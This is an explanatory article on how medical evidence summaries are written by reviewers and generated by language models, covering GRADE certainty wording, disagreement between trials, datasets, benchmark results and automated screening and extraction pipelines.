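# Generating narrative evidence summaries from multiple medical studies: methods, disagreement between studies, and evaluation

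## How medical evidence is summarised by hand

An evidence summary is a short prose statement of what a set of medical studies shows on one clinical question, such as whether inhaled antibiotics help people with cystic fibrosis. Doctors, guideline panels and patients rely on these summaries because few of them have time to read the studies. Trained reviewers have written them by hand for decades, usually at the end of a much longer document. Since about 2020, researchers have also built systems in which a language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict and produce text, generates the summary from the studies. Writing a summary involves shortening text, but most of the work is deciding how far to believe each study and what to make of studies that disagree.

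### Studies, reviews and questions

A primary study reports original research on patients. For questions about treatment, reviewers most trust randomised controlled trials, in which researchers assign patients by chance to the treatment or to a comparison such as a placebo. Any differences between the two groups at the start should then be due to chance. In an observational study, doctors and patients choose the treatment, so the people who received it may have been healthier or sicker to begin with than those who did not.

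A systematic review brings together the primary studies on one question and reports what they show as a whole. Reviewers set out the question and the search in advance, look for every study that qualifies, and judge how well each one was run. Cochrane, an international organisation founded in 1993, publishes many of the best-known reviews. Reviewers usually split the question into four parts, known as PICO: population, intervention, comparator and outcome. In the cystic fibrosis case, the population is people with the disease and a lasting lung infection, the intervention is an inhaled antibiotic, the comparator is a placebo or a different antibiotic, and the outcome is lung function or the number of flare-ups (exacerbations).

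When studies are similar enough, reviewers pool their numerical results into one weighted estimate, a method called meta-analysis. When the studies differ too much, reviewers describe the results in words. Either way, the review ends with a few sentences of conclusions. Wallace, Saha and colleagues (2020) collected 4,528 Cochrane reviews for *Generating (Factual?) Narrative Summaries of RCTs*, with an average of ten trials per review. The trial abstracts averaged 245 words, and the "Authors' conclusions" passages of the reviews averaged 75. The researchers used these passages as reference conclusions, the human-written texts against which researchers compare generated ones.

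### What a single result means

Many trials count events, such as deaths or infections, and report a risk ratio, which is the risk in the treated group divided by the risk in the comparison group. A ratio of 1 means no difference, and 0.75 means the risk is a quarter lower. The ratio alone does not show how much a patient benefits. In *Completing 'Summary of findings' tables and grading the certainty of the evidence*, Schünemann, Higgins and colleagues (2024) point out that a risk ratio of 0.75 lowers a risk of 80% to 60%, but a risk of 20% only to 15%.

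Any such figure comes from a limited number of patients, so researchers report a 95% confidence interval with it. BCcampus' *Fundamental Statistics* explains that if researchers repeated the study endlessly and computed an interval each time, 95% of the intervals would contain the true effect, provided the assumptions behind the calculation hold. It lists as a common mistake the belief that the true value has a 95% chance of lying inside the one interval reported. In practice, most people treat the interval as a range of plausible values, which is wide for small studies and narrow for large ones.

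A result is usually called statistically significant if data at least as far from "no effect" as those observed would occur less than 5% of the time when the treatment does nothing. For a risk ratio, this roughly means that the 95% confidence interval excludes 1.

Results that are not statistically significant are easy to misreport. A table in Schünemann and colleagues covers probiotics for children on antibiotics. Among children over five (four studies, 624 children), 11.2% had diarrhoea without probiotics and 9% with them, a risk ratio of 0.81 with a confidence interval from 0.53 to 1.21. The interval includes 1, so the result is not significant, but it is compatible with anything from nearly halving the risk to raising it by a fifth. The table's conclusion is that probiotics "may decrease" diarrhoea in this group. Writing that they do not work would wrongly present an uncertain result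 as evidence of no effect.

Reviewers make mistakes with statistical significance often enough that Cochrane EPOC, a group covering the organisation of health care, told its authors to stop calling results "significant" or "non-significant" and to describe the size of the effect and the quality of the evidence in plain language (*Results should not be reported as statistically significant or statistically non-significant*, 2013). The advice has not solved the problem. In 2,337 Cochrane reviews, *Beyond statistical significance* found only 139 cases in which authors drew attention to a meaningful difference despite a non-significant result. In about a quarter of those cases, they claimed a benefit or harm without mentioning the uncertainty.

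### Why studies of one question disagree

Some disagreement between trials is due to chance. If a treatment truly lowers a risk from 20% to 15%, then in trials with 100 patients in each group, the treated patients would have more events than the untreated ones about 15% of the time, and only about 15% of the trials would find a significant benefit. With 2,000 patients in each group, nearly every trial would find one. A reader who counts the verdicts of ten small trials will therefore see mixed results, although the treatment works equally well in all ten.

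Heterogeneity is variation between study results beyond what chance would produce. Cochrane's handbook for reviewers traces it to two sources, one of which is clinical differences between trials, such as different patients, doses, drugs or outcomes. Schünemann and colleagues give the example of carotid endarterectomy, an operation to clear a narrowed artery in the neck. It benefits patients who have symptoms and a narrowing of 70% to 99%, but it appears to harm patients without symptoms whose narrowing is below 30%, so an average over both groups would not describe the effect on either.

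The other source is the way researchers ran the trials. A trial can mislead if staff could foresee which treatment the next patient would get, if patients or assessors knew who was taking what, if many patients dropped out, or if researchers reported only the outcomes that came out well. Reviewers speak of the *risk* of bias because such flaws make a distorted result more likely but don't prove that the result is wrong. Cochrane advises reviewers to draw weaker conclusions when all the trials are flawed, even if their results agree. Trials can also go unpublished, usually those that found no effect. Schünemann and colleagues cite 14 studies of flavonoids for haemorrhoids that showed large apparent benefits but had only 1,432 patients in all and heavy sponsor involvement, so other trials may have gone unpublished.

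Trial authors sometimes describe their results more favourably than the data warrant, which researchers call spin, and most readers encounter it in the abstract. Wallace and colleagues say that review authors should see through it. One of their examples is the abstract of a trial completed by 18 patients on inhaled colistin, an antibiotic, and 11 on placebo. In it, the researchers recommend the drug for patients with cystic fibrosis and chronic infection. A reviewer would use the numbers and disregard the recommendation, but a program that reads only abstracts receives both, worded with equal confidence.

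For *MS²*, DeYoung, Beltagy and colleagues (2021) assembled about 20,000 reviews and the 470,000 studies behind them, and used a classifier to label each finding as an increase, a decrease or no change. Only 53.8% of the study findings matched the direction in the review. Some of the mismatch must come from classifier errors, and some from small trials whose non-significant results were labelled "no change". Even after allowing generously for both, a summariser that relies on any one study will often be wrong about the overall evidence.

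### Certainty and the words for it

Most reviewers now rate how far they trust a body of evidence with GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation), a system that over 100 organisations have adopted, the World Health Organization among them. It has four levels: high, moderate, low and very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high and evidence from observational studies generally at low. Reviewers then lower the rating, usually by one level at a time, for any of five reasons:

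- risk of bias in the studies;
- inconsistency, meaning heterogeneity that nobody can explain;
- indirectness, where the studies looked at somewhat different patients, treatments or outcomes from those in the question;
- imprecision, meaning few patients or events and wide intervals;
- signs of publication bias.

Each outcome gets its own evidence rating, so one review can include several. In a table on compression stockings for long flights, Schünemann and colleagues rate the evidence high for symptomless clots, moderate for clots in surface veins and low for swelling.

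*GRADE guidelines 26* (Santesso, Glenton and colleagues, 2019) sets out a template with different wording for each level of certainty and size of effect. Its core, for a treatment X, is as follows.

| Certainty | Moderate reduction | Trivial effect or none |
|---|---|---|
| High | X reduces the outcome | X results in little to no difference |
| Moderate | X probably reduces the outcome | X probably results in little to no difference |
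| Low | X may reduce the outcome | X may result in little to no difference |
| Very low | The evidence is very uncertain about the effect of X | The evidence is very uncertain about the effect of X |

"Likely" can replace "probably", and when certainty is low, "the evidence suggests" can replace "may". The best estimate determines how the size of the effect is described, while the width of the confidence interval goes into the certainty rating. Santesso and colleagues imagine a treatment that raises quality of life by 1.5 points, with an interval from −1.2 to 4.2, where 1 point matters to patients and the certainty is low. The summary should say that the treatment "may increase" quality of life. If the estimate were 0.3 points, with an interval from −1.8 to 2.3, it should say that the treatment may have little to no effect. Both intervals include zero, so a reader who looked only at significance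 would report the two results identically.

A single adverb therefore conveys more information than the ordinary reader is likely to realise. Although these words are widely used, there is limited evidence that they work as intended. The template is based on workshops and a survey of 110 people, of whom 72% called themselves methodologists and only 13% readers of reviews. Even these respondents noted that "may" can sound like "may or may not".

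### The case for automation

DeYoung and colleagues estimate that a systematic review takes one to two years of work. *Data extraction methods for systematic review (semi)automation* cites an analysis of 195 reviews that took 67 weeks on average to write and publish. *Study-based registers reduce waste in systematic reviewing* reports a median of 2.4 years from a Cochrane protocol, the plan that reviewers publish beforehand, to the finished review. Reviews can also take longer than planned. *How long does it take to complete and publish a systematic review* reports that reviewers of animal studies planned for a median of 6.8 months but needed 11.5 to reach submission.

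Researchers were publishing around 120 trials a day when DeYoung and colleagues wrote, up from 75 in 2010. In their collection, the median review dates from 2016 and the median study from 2007. They interpret the gap as delay, which is only partly fair, since a review that covers twenty years of research will have an old median study however quickly it is written. Still, many questions have no review, and many others have only an outdated one.

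Several techniques recur in attempts to close the gap. Fine-tuning trains an existing language model further on examples of the task, here sets of trial abstracts paired with the conclusions that reviewers wrote. Prompting gives a trained model written instructions without changing the model. In abstractive summarisation the model writes new sentences, whereas an extractive system copies sentences from its sources. In retrieval-augmented generation, software searches a collection of documents and gives the passages it finds to the model, which writes its answer from them.

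### One question, two conclusions

Wallace and colleagues give an example of what a summary can leave out. A 2011 Cochrane review of 19 trials with 1,724 participants asked whether inhaled antibiotics help people with cystic fibrosis. The researchers gave the trials' titles and abstracts to a fine-tuned system built on BART, a 2019 language model that is primitive by today's standards, and compared its output with the reviewers' conclusion, as shown below.

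| | Reviewers' conclusion | Generated summary |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of the claim | "probably improves" | "are effective" |
| What gets better | Lung function and the rate of exacerbations | Lung infection with the bacterium *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* |
| Size of the benefit | No pooled estimate possible | No mention |
| Best-supported drug | Inhaled tobramycin | No mention |
| Open questions | Whether the benefit lasts; what resistant bacteria will mean | Long-term safety and efficacy; effects on illness and death |

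The generated text is fluent and on topic, and a hurried reader might mistake it for the original. It keeps the call for longer trials but drops "probably", which by GRADE's wording raises the claim from moderate to high certainty. It also omits that the benefit could not be quantified because the trials differed too much in design and reporting, and it leaves out the concern about resistance, which had risen more in the treated patients. The most important omission for clinicians is the drug's name. Eight of the trials had studied tobramycin, and a statement that inhaled antibiotics as a class are effective does not help a doctor choose which one to prescribe.

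The human conclusion is a judgement, however, and it has changed over the years. An earlier meta-analysis, *Nebulised antipseudomonal antibiotic therapy in cystic fibrosis*, found that the individual trials conflicted but that pooling them established a benefit. The Cochrane version of the review, *Nebulised anti-pseudomonal antibiotics for cystic fibrosis* (2003), stated without qualification that the treatment "improves lung function" and did not favour any drug. It drew on 11 trials, one of which supplied 68% of the participants. By 2011 there were more trials, and the wording had changed to the more cautious "probably improves".

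Cochrane's 2022 update, *Inhaling antibiotics to treat lung infection in people with cystic fibrosis*, covers 18 trials with 3,042 people, after the reviewers raised the minimum treatment length from four weeks to three months. This time they could pool three trials on exacerbations, which gave a risk ratio of 0.66 (confidence interval 0.47 to 0.93), and they rated the evidence as low-certainty. Their results section accordingly says that inhaled antibiotics "may" reduce exacerbations, but their conclusion says "probably". A generated summary that said "may" would match the reviewers' rating but differ from the reference conclusion.

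## Generating a conclusion directly from study abstracts

The generated cystic fibrosis summary came from the simplest design, in which software joins the study abstracts into one long input and a language model writes a conclusion from it in a single pass. No separate step extracts the numbers, rates the risk of bias or pools the results, so any weighing of the evidence has to happen inside the model as it generates the text.

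Researchers adopted this design because published reviews supply thousands of training examples with little extra work. During fine-tuning, the model receives the abstracts and predicts the reviewers' conclusion word by word, and the training algorithm adjusts its parameters to reduce the errors. The examples don't include the reviewers' reasons for trusting one trial more than another, so the model has to infer them from the abstracts and conclusions.

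### Published reviews as training examples

Two datasets opened this line of work: the Cochrane collection of Wallace and colleagues and the MS² collection of DeYoung and colleagues.

| | Cochrane collection (2020) | MS² (2021) |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews | 4,528 | About 20,000 |
| Studies per review, on average | 10 | 23 |
| Kinds of study | Randomised trials | Trials, cohort studies and other observational studies |
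| Input | Titles and abstracts of the trials | Abstracts of the studies and the review's statement of its question |
| Target | The "Authors' conclusions" passage | Sentences on the overall findings, usually two |

Cochrane reviews put their conclusions under a fixed heading, so Wallace and colleagues could copy them. Reviews in other journals follow no such rule, so DeYoung and colleagues trained a classifier on 3,000 hand-labelled sentences to find the ones that state a review's findings. They checked the 4,519 sentences it picked out in the test set and corrected 1,109 of them, about a quarter. They did not check the much larger training set by hand, so the summarization model probably learned from targets with a similar share of mistakes.

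The selection can also remove caveats. From an MS² review of vitamin B12 tablets for elderly patients, the classifier kept the review's sentences on better blood values and on avoiding the discomfort of monthly injections. It discarded the warning that nobody had yet adequately documented the effect in patients with severe neurological symptoms. A model trained on many such targets would learn to write confident conclusions.

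A more basic difficulty is that reviewers read whole papers, and often their appendices, while the model gets only abstracts. Ha, Favre and Portet (2026), in *MedMeta*, built a newer test of the same task. They gave the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash the conclusions of 1,463 published meta-analyses and the abstracts of the studies behind each one, and asked whether a reader could reasonably infer the conclusion from the abstracts. Only 187 (13%) scored above their cut-off. The cut-off was strict and a model did the rating, so the true share may well be higher. Still, a summariser that fails to reproduce a reference conclusion may sometimes have lacked the information to do so.

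### The 2020 system step by step

Wallace and colleagues built their system on BART, which uses an encoder to convert the input into numerical representations and a decoder to write the output from them one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. BART's developers had trained it on more than 160 gigabytes of general text by damaging passages, for example by hiding words or shuffling sentences, and making the model restore the original. Wallace and colleagues started from a copy that had already been trained to summarise news articles. They trained most versions of it further to write abstracts from about 60,000 full reports of randomised trials, then fine-tuned every version on 3,619 of the Cochrane reviews.

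BART accepts at most 1,024 tokens, but the ten abstracts in an average review, at 245 words each, come to about 2,450 words, so more than half of the text never reached the model. The software put in the titles first, then took sentences alternately from the beginnings and ends of the abstracts, choosing among the trials in random order, until the space ran out. This is a sensible way to capture each trial's aim and conclusion, but the conclusion is the authors' own interpretation, including any spin, and the numerical results usually come earlier in the abstract.

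The researchers tried two ways of improving the input. One was tagging, which they call decoration. Other programs marked the passages that describe the population, the intervention and the outcomes, as well as the sentence that appears to state the main finding, so the model did not have to work out which parts of an abstract matter.

In sorting, the software filled the limited space with the most trustworthy trials. It ranked each trial by its number of patients multiplied by the estimated probability that its risk of bias was low. A trial with 400 patients and a probability of 0.3 scores 120, so it goes in ahead of a trial with 100 patients and a probability of 0.9, which scores 90. A program called RobotReviewer estimated both quantities from the abstract, although abstracts seldom describe how staff concealed the allocation or handled drop-outs. Sorting affects only which text gets in,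 and nothing in the input marks one included trial as deserving more weight than another.

A doctor then compared the output of five versions with the reviewers' conclusions for 100 reviews. "Factual" in the table means that the summary scored above 3 out of 5 for agreement with the reviewers on the key findings.

| Version | Fluent, out of 100 | Factual, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| News summariser, fine-tuned on reviews | 90 | 40 |
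| With extra practice on trial reports | 97 | 34 |
| With extra practice and tagging | 96 | 54 |
| With extra practice and sorting | 93 | 46 |
| With extra practice, tagging and sorting | 88 | 47 |

Tagging raised the number of factual summaries from 34 to 54 and the average score from 2.92 to 3.46. The two versions differ only in the tags, so these gains show the effect of tagging alone. They overstate the overall progress, because the extra training on trial reports had apparently made the system worse. The tagged version produced 14 more factual summaries than the plain news summariser. Combining tagging with sorting did no better than sorting alone. A second doctor, who scored a smaller sample, gave higher marks but ranked the versions in broadly the same order.

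Nearly all the summaries read well, including the many that were wrong, so readers can't judge a summary's accuracy by how well it is written.

### Encoding studies separately or together

MS² has 23 studies per review, which made the length problem worse, and DeYoung and colleagues tested two ways around it. In one, BART encodes each abstract separately, with the review's research question attached, and the decoder receives the concatenated encodings. No abstract can affect how the model represents another, so the model can compare studies only while the decoder is writing.

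The other design uses the Longformer Encoder-Decoder, a model for long documents that accepts up to 16,000 tokens. It takes all the abstracts as one text and can relate them to each other while encoding them. One would expect this to help with contradictory trials, because the model could detect the disagreement at that stage.

Encoding the abstracts jointly rather than separately made almost no difference to agreement with the reference on the direction of effect. On a scale from 0 to 100, separate encoding scored 46.5 and joint encoding 45.0. One likely reason is that the joint encoder limits how information passes between studies. To save memory, it has each token attend mainly to its neighbours within a window of 512 tokens, and an average abstract in MS² has 365. Information can pass between studies that are far apart in the input only indirectly, largely through the statement of the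 question, which every part of the input shares.

To see what the summaries got wrong, the team sampled 150 reviews and labelled the main claim of each generated summary and each reference. They dropped 17 reviews whose reference made no claim about effectiveness. The remaining 133 divide as follows.

| Generated summary | Reference: positive effect | Reference: no effect | Reference: negative effect | Reference: insufficient evidence | Total |
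|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive effect | 56 | 3 | 1 | 19 | 79 |
| No effect | 13 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 25 |
| Negative effect | 0 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| Insufficient evidence | 5 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 11 |
| Garbled, off topic or no claim | 8 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 11 |
| Total | 82 | 5 | 7 | 39 | 133 |

The system's verdict matched the reference's in 67 of 133 reviews, or 50%. This is a poor result, because a program that ignored the studies and always wrote that the treatment works would have matched the 82 references that reported a positive effect. Assigning the system's own verdicts to the reviews at random would have matched about 53, so the information it extracted from the abstracts added about 14 correct answers.

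The system reported a benefit where the reviewers had found harm only once, and it never did the opposite. Most of its errors were about how strong the evidence was. Of the 39 reference summaries that called the evidence insufficient, the system reproduced that judgment in 5 and claimed a benefit in 19. It also reported 25 times that a treatment had no effect, and the reviewers agreed only once. In ten of those 25 cases, the reviewers had called the evidence insufficient. Cochrane warns its reviewers against confusing an uncertain result with a negative one in this way.

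One review asked whether surgery helps patients whose neuroendocrine tumours, a type of hormone-related cancer, have spread to the liver. The reviewers concluded that surgery relieves symptoms and is associated with favourable survival, although the disease progresses in most patients. The generated conclusion was that surgery "has been shown to improve survival". The same phrase appears in the review's background statement, which was part of the model's input, so the model may have repeated what the reviewers believed before they looked at the studies.

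In another case, the reviewers found that acupuncture relieves low back pain better than no treatment but no better than sham acupuncture. The generated text contained only the phrases "insufficient evidence" and "limited evidence", and omitted the main finding, that the two comparisons had different results.

Comparing a summary with the reviewers' prose is only one possible test, and any looseness in their wording affects the result. *Do Multi-Document Summarization Models Synthesize?* (2023) used about 2,600 Cochrane reviews that include statistical results and cover 16,500 trials. The researchers could therefore check whether a summary claimed a significant effect when the pooled estimate showed one. This check does not depend on the reviewers' phrasing, but it brings back the 5% cut-off, to which Cochrane objects.

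### Prompting a large model

By 2023, researchers could prompt a large model instead of training one for the task. In *Summarizing, Simplifying, and Synthesizing Medical Evidence Using GPT-3 (with Varying Success)*, Shaib, Li and colleagues (2023) tested one of the first such models, OpenAI's GPT-3 (text-davinci-003), on 50 Cochrane reviews. For about 41% of the reviews, the abstracts still did not fit in the model's input, so the team worked in two steps. They had GPT-3 summarise each abstract separately, then gave it all the summaries and asked what the evidence concluded about the review's title.

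Three people with medical training judged the results. They found that the short summaries supported most of the conclusions, but more than half of the conclusions disagreed with those of the reviewers. GPT-3 reported a benefit in most of its conclusions, more often than the reviewers did. Giving it up to five worked examples in the prompt did not seem to help.

The two-step design probably caused part of the disagreement. In a separate experiment in the same paper, GPT-3 summarised 100 individual trials with the prompt that the team reused for the first step. The summaries were generally accurate, but 41 of them left out the number of patients. A model given summaries without patient numbers cannot give a trial of 2,000 people more weight than a trial of 20. The judges would not have noticed this problem, because they compared each conclusion with the short summaries and not with the original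 abstracts.

GPT-3 also copied heavily. More than 70% of its summaries took at least a quarter of their sentences almost word for word from the input. Copying keeps a summary close to its sources but can still mislead. For example, one trial report stated that its study suggested that raising the dose of inhaled steroids at the start of an asthma attack was ineffective. GPT-3 kept nearly the same wording but attributed the finding to "the evidence", presenting one trial's conclusion as the conclusion of all the trials.

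According to another sentence, dexamethasone, a steroid, had a "beneficial effect" in pregnancy, reducing variation in the fetal heart rate by 19% and fetal breathing movements by 85%. The closest sentence in the abstracts has the same figures for betamethasone, a different steroid, and does not describe the reductions as beneficial.

Tang, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating large language models on medical evidence summarization*, set an easier task that people sometimes confuse with this one. They tested GPT-3.5 and ChatGPT on Cochrane reviews from six clinical fields, but the input was the abstract of the review itself with the conclusion removed. The reviewers had already selected the trials, pooled the numbers and often graded the certainty, so all that remained was to put the results into four sentences. ChatGPT did this fairly well when it received only the review's objectives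 and main results. Fewer than 10% of its summaries contained statements that the source did not support, and the raters picked its version as the best about half the time. They chose the reviewers' own conclusion 34% of the time. (They could choose more than one.)

ChatGPT's summaries were less complete and contained more errors when it received the whole abstract, including the search methods and selection criteria. The extra text was accurate and relevant to the review, so giving a model of that generation more to read could lower the quality of its answer.

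The errors that Tang and colleagues collected are interesting because the correct answer was usually in front of the model. They sorted them into three kinds:

- misinterpretation, where the summary contradicts the results or changes how certain they are;
- fabrication, where nothing in the source supports or refutes the statement;
- attribute errors, where a detail is missing, invented or wrong, such as the subtype of dementia or the number of trials.

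One review found moderate-certainty evidence that patients with narrowed brain arteries have a higher short-term risk of stroke and death if they have a procedure to open the arteries in addition to drug treatment. A generated summary described the certainty as low, which might lead a patient to discount the warning. A model that can misreport a certainty rating stated in its source has little chance of producing the right one from trial abstracts, which don't include a rating.

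### Grouping the claims before writing

Human reviewers usually group studies before summarizing them, perhaps by drug or by outcome, and draw conclusions within each group. *Leveraging Hierarchical Organization for Medical Multi-document Summarization* (Hsu, Mei and Wang, 2025) tested whether models also benefit from organizing studies this way.

They took 30 Cochrane topics with an average of about 25 studies each. Claude 2, a model from the company Anthropic, had already reduced every study to a one-sentence claim, and a model had arranged the claims in a tree of topics and subtopics. Human experts had also corrected the trees. The researchers then compared three kinds of input:

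- in the plain version, the model received the claims as one flat list;
- in the hierarchical version, it received them as a nested list under their topic headings;
- in the recursive version, it summarised each of the smallest groups, then summarised those summaries, and continued up the tree to a single conclusion.

GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and the much smaller Mistral-7B wrote the summaries, but only Mistral-7B used the recursive method. Four people with advanced degrees in biomedical subjects compared pairs of texts without knowing where they came from. Each row of the table gives the share of roughly 45 comparisons that the text won.

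| Text | Preferred overall | Clearer | More relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cochrane reviewers | 20% | 9% | 58% |
| GPT-4, plain | 54% | 57% | 32% |
| GPT-4, hierarchical | 57% | 52% | 50% |
| Claude 3 Opus, plain | 81% | 81% | 16% |
| Claude 3 Opus, hierarchical | 58% | 76% | 11% |
| Mistral-7B, plain | 36% | 30% | 40% |
| Mistral-7B, hierarchical | 39% | 41% | 37% |
| Mistral-7B, recursive with expert-corrected tree | 58% | 62% | 27% |

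The hierarchy helped the small model, especially in its recursive version. It did little for GPT-4, and Claude 3 Opus won far fewer comparisons with the hierarchy than without it. In a further round, raters directly compared each model's hierarchical and plain summaries, and they clearly preferred the hierarchical ones overall only for Mistral-7B. Grouping the claims seems to help with something that larger models can already do without it.

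The 20% for the human reviewers is easy to overinterpret because their text differed in scope from the models'. It combined the main results with the conclusions, included the statistics and ran to about 379 words. The models were told to write only a succinct conclusion, and Claude 3 Opus used fewer than 200 words. Raters who had no patient to treat preferred the short, clear text. They still judged the reviewers' version the most relevant to the topic, although they agreed poorly on relevance.

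Readers also did not always prefer the summaries that scored higher for accuracy. Two other experts scored each summary against ten of the original study abstracts. The recursive method lowered Mistral-7B's factuality score from 3.18 to 2.70 out of 5 and its coverage score from 3.86 to 3.51, even though readers liked the result much better. However, the experts scored whether a summary accurately reflected the key claim of each individual abstract, which favors text that goes through the studies one by one over text that reports a pooled result. The Cochrane reviewers scored lowest, at 2.30.

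### Tests from 2026

The models discussed so far are old by the standards of late 2026, and newer results exist for tasks of different breadth. *MedConclusion* (2026) covers the narrowest task, in which a model reads the structured abstract of one paper with the conclusion removed and has to write the missing conclusion. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 came first on all five measures scored by another language model, but the strong models were hard to tell apart. Because the task uses only one source, these results are little evidence of how well models weigh several studies against each other.

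The benchmark by Ha and colleagues is the direct successor to the 2020 experiments. It contains 81 meta-analyses, published between 2018 and 2025 and based on 2,250 studies, selected from 187 whose conclusions seemed inferable from abstracts. Three language models scored each generated conclusion from 0 to 5 against the published one. The researchers varied the generating model's input, as shown here for three of the seven models tested.

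| Input | Gemini 2.5 Flash | o4-mini | Gemma 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title of the meta-analysis only | 2.10 | 2.00 | 1.60 |
| Title only, with prompting to reason in steps and revise | 2.90 | 2.70 | 1.77 |
| Title and all the correct abstracts | 3.16 | 2.79 | 2.58 |
| Title and abstracts found by search, ten per sub-question | 3.17 | 2.94 | 2.31 |
| Title and abstracts with their findings reversed | 1.01 | 1.19 | 0.98 |

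The best model scored little more than 3 out of 5, even though it was given every relevant abstract and the questions were chosen to be answerable. Input length was no longer the obstacle, since the typical meta-analysis supplied only 11 abstracts. The models date from 2025, so stronger ones may do better.

The second row is a bigger problem for the benchmark because some models gained little from seeing the studies. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 2.70 without any studies and 2.79 with all of them, a difference well within the margin of error, and Gemini 2.5 Flash gained only 0.26. The models may have memorized some of the published meta-analyses, or a title such as "drug A for condition B" and some general medical knowledge may be enough to write a conclusion that scores respectably. Either way, much of the score does not measure how well a model used the evidence. Gemma 27B, a smaller open model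 from Google, had less prior knowledge and gained much more from the studies, rising from 1.77 to 2.58.

For the last row, the researchers reversed the findings in every abstract, so that a drug that had worked now appeared to fail. All seven models followed the false abstracts and scored about 1. A summariser is supposed to report what the studies found. If it rejected eleven unanimous abstracts because they contradicted its training, it would also reject eleven sound trials that had overturned an old belief. Ha and colleagues treat following false abstracts as a dangerous weakness, and it would be one if a clinician gave a model fraudulent or garbled papers. The test does show that these models could follow the abstracts closely, which makes the small gains in the other rows harder to attribute to a failure to read them.

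*MetaSyn* (2026) extends the task to an entire meta-analysis, with 422 examples that experts selected from Nature Portfolio journals. On this benchmark, AI systems still fell short at several stages.

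## Selecting, extracting and appraising studies before writing

A system can work in stages, as human reviewers do, instead of writing a conclusion straight from the abstracts. The software finds the studies, copies their results into a table, rates how well researchers ran each study, pools the numbers, and writes only from that table. Each stage uses the output of the one before.

| Stage | What goes in | What comes out | How it fails |
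|---|---|---|---|
| Search | A clinical question in PICO form | Up to thousands of titles and abstracts | The query misses relevant studies |
| Screening | Those records and the eligibility rules | A list of included studies | Eligible studies drop out, irrelevant ones stay in |
| Extraction | The text of each included study | Patients, treatments, event counts, effect estimates | A number is missing, or belongs to another outcome, group or date |
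| Appraisal | The study's methods and, ideally, its protocol | A risk-of-bias rating | Sound trials get poor ratings, or flaws go unnoticed |
| Pooling and grading | The table of results and ratings | A pooled estimate and a certainty rating | Wrong inputs produce a precise wrong answer |
| Writing | The finished table | The evidence summary | The text omits or alters what the table contains |

### Finding the studies

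A study that the search misses is lost to every later stage. In *Accelerating clinical evidence synthesis with large language models*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested this step with TrialMind, a pipeline that uses GPT-4. For 100 published reviews of cancer treatments, they measured the share of the reviewed studies that each method found in PubMed, the main medical database. Simply asking GPT-4 for a query recovered 7%, while TrialMind, which generates many search terms and then refines them, recovered 78%. The reported "human" figure of 19% comes from key terms that the researchers expanded with a medical vocabulary. A real review team would revise its query after seeing the first results, so the comparison overstates TrialMind's advantage over human reviewers.

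Wide searches also leave more records to sort. For reviews of immunotherapy, TrialMind found 22,084 records, while the plain GPT-4 query found 27. TrialMind then writes eligibility criteria, scores each record against each one, and ranks the records by total score. Among 2,000 candidates per review, the top 50 contained 65% to 71% of the right studies, depending on the type of treatment, so a reviewer who stopped there would miss about a third of them. TrialsSummarizer, an earlier system, also ranks trials before summarising them.

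Other systems make a yes-or-no decision on each abstract. Hilkenmeier, Stoltenberg and Stierle (2026), in *Using full agreement across multiple large language models for title-and-abstract screening*, reanalysed earlier tests and found that single models usually catch most of the relevant studies, but that on average fewer than one in three of the records they accept is relevant. They propose accepting a decision only when three models from different companies agree, and sending the rest to a person. On 471 abstracts, GPT-4, Gemini Pro 1.0 and Claude 3 Sonnet agreed on 85%. Within that group, 92% of the accepted records were relevant, compared with 78% when the majority decided every case. Part of the gain comes from leaving the disputed abstracts, which are presumably the hard ones, out of the score. In one of the six datasets, the three models still wrongly rejected 15% of the relevant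 studies among the abstracts they agreed on.

Newer models don't clearly solve the problem. In *MetaSyn*, a specially trained search program supplied 200 abstracts per question, which included 92% of the articles that the original reviewers had used. GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.1 then wrote reports that listed only 48% to 51% of those articles. Irrelevant abstracts didn't cause the omissions, because GPT-5.4 still listed only 48% when the researchers gave it only the correct articles. Eight of its 86 reports in that test included no studies.

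The models may have discarded relevant studies because they saw titles and abstracts, while the reviewers could read the papers. One of the hardest questions concerned women's role in delivering water and sanitation programmes, which titles seldom mention. Rejecting a study whose abstract doesn't show that it qualifies is defensible, but a reviewer would read the full text first. Another possible explanation is that the model was writing a report and left out some of the studies it had accepted. This seems less likely, because a version that screened each abstract separately did worse, keeping only 49% of the relevant articles it had found.

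Otto-SR, a workflow from the University of Toronto, has the best screening figures. In *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, Cao reports a test on 32,357 records from five reviews, in which otto-SR caught 96.7% of the eligible studies and graduate-level human screeners caught 81.7%. Both rejected about 98% of the ineligible records, which still leaves more than 600 ineligible papers that someone has to read and discard.

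Irrelevant studies may matter less than missing ones, since noisy retrieval only slightly lowered the performance of the stronger models in the MedMeta benchmark. Duplicates are more awkward because researchers often publish one trial as a main paper, a registry entry and several follow-ups, and a system that treats these as separate studies counts the same patients twice. In *MetaRigor*, Xie, Li and colleagues (2026) built a system that groups reports by trial before extracting anything. It recovered the complete set of reports for 22 of 25 studies, compared with 15 for the best of the other systems they tested.

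### Copying out the results

To pool an outcome that patients either have or don't have, such as death, a reviewer needs the number of events and the number of patients in each group of each study. For a measurement such as blood pressure, the reviewer needs the mean, the standard deviation and the number of patients in each group. These numbers are harder to extract than the rest of a paper. In the immunotherapy reviews, TrialMind correctly extracted 95% of the details of study design, 74% of the details about patients, and 42% of the results. A separate procedure that locates the outcome and then uses code for the calculations raised accuracy on results to 70%, compared with 54% for plain GPT-4 with human help on the arithmetic.

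*Performance of large language models and prompt engineering strategies for data extraction* shows the same gap on 36 studies. GPT-4o correctly filled 82% of the cells for background details, but only 64% of those for outcomes.

| Test | Model or system | What it extracted | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, immunotherapy reviews | TrialMind | Results, with the separate procedure | 70% |
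| *Performance of large language models and prompt engineering strategies for data extraction* | GPT-4o | Outcome cells | 64% |
| Xie and colleagues | MetaRigor, with DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Numbers needed for pooling | 89% |
| Cao | otto-SR | All data points | 93% |
| Cao | Graduate-level researchers | All data points | 80% |

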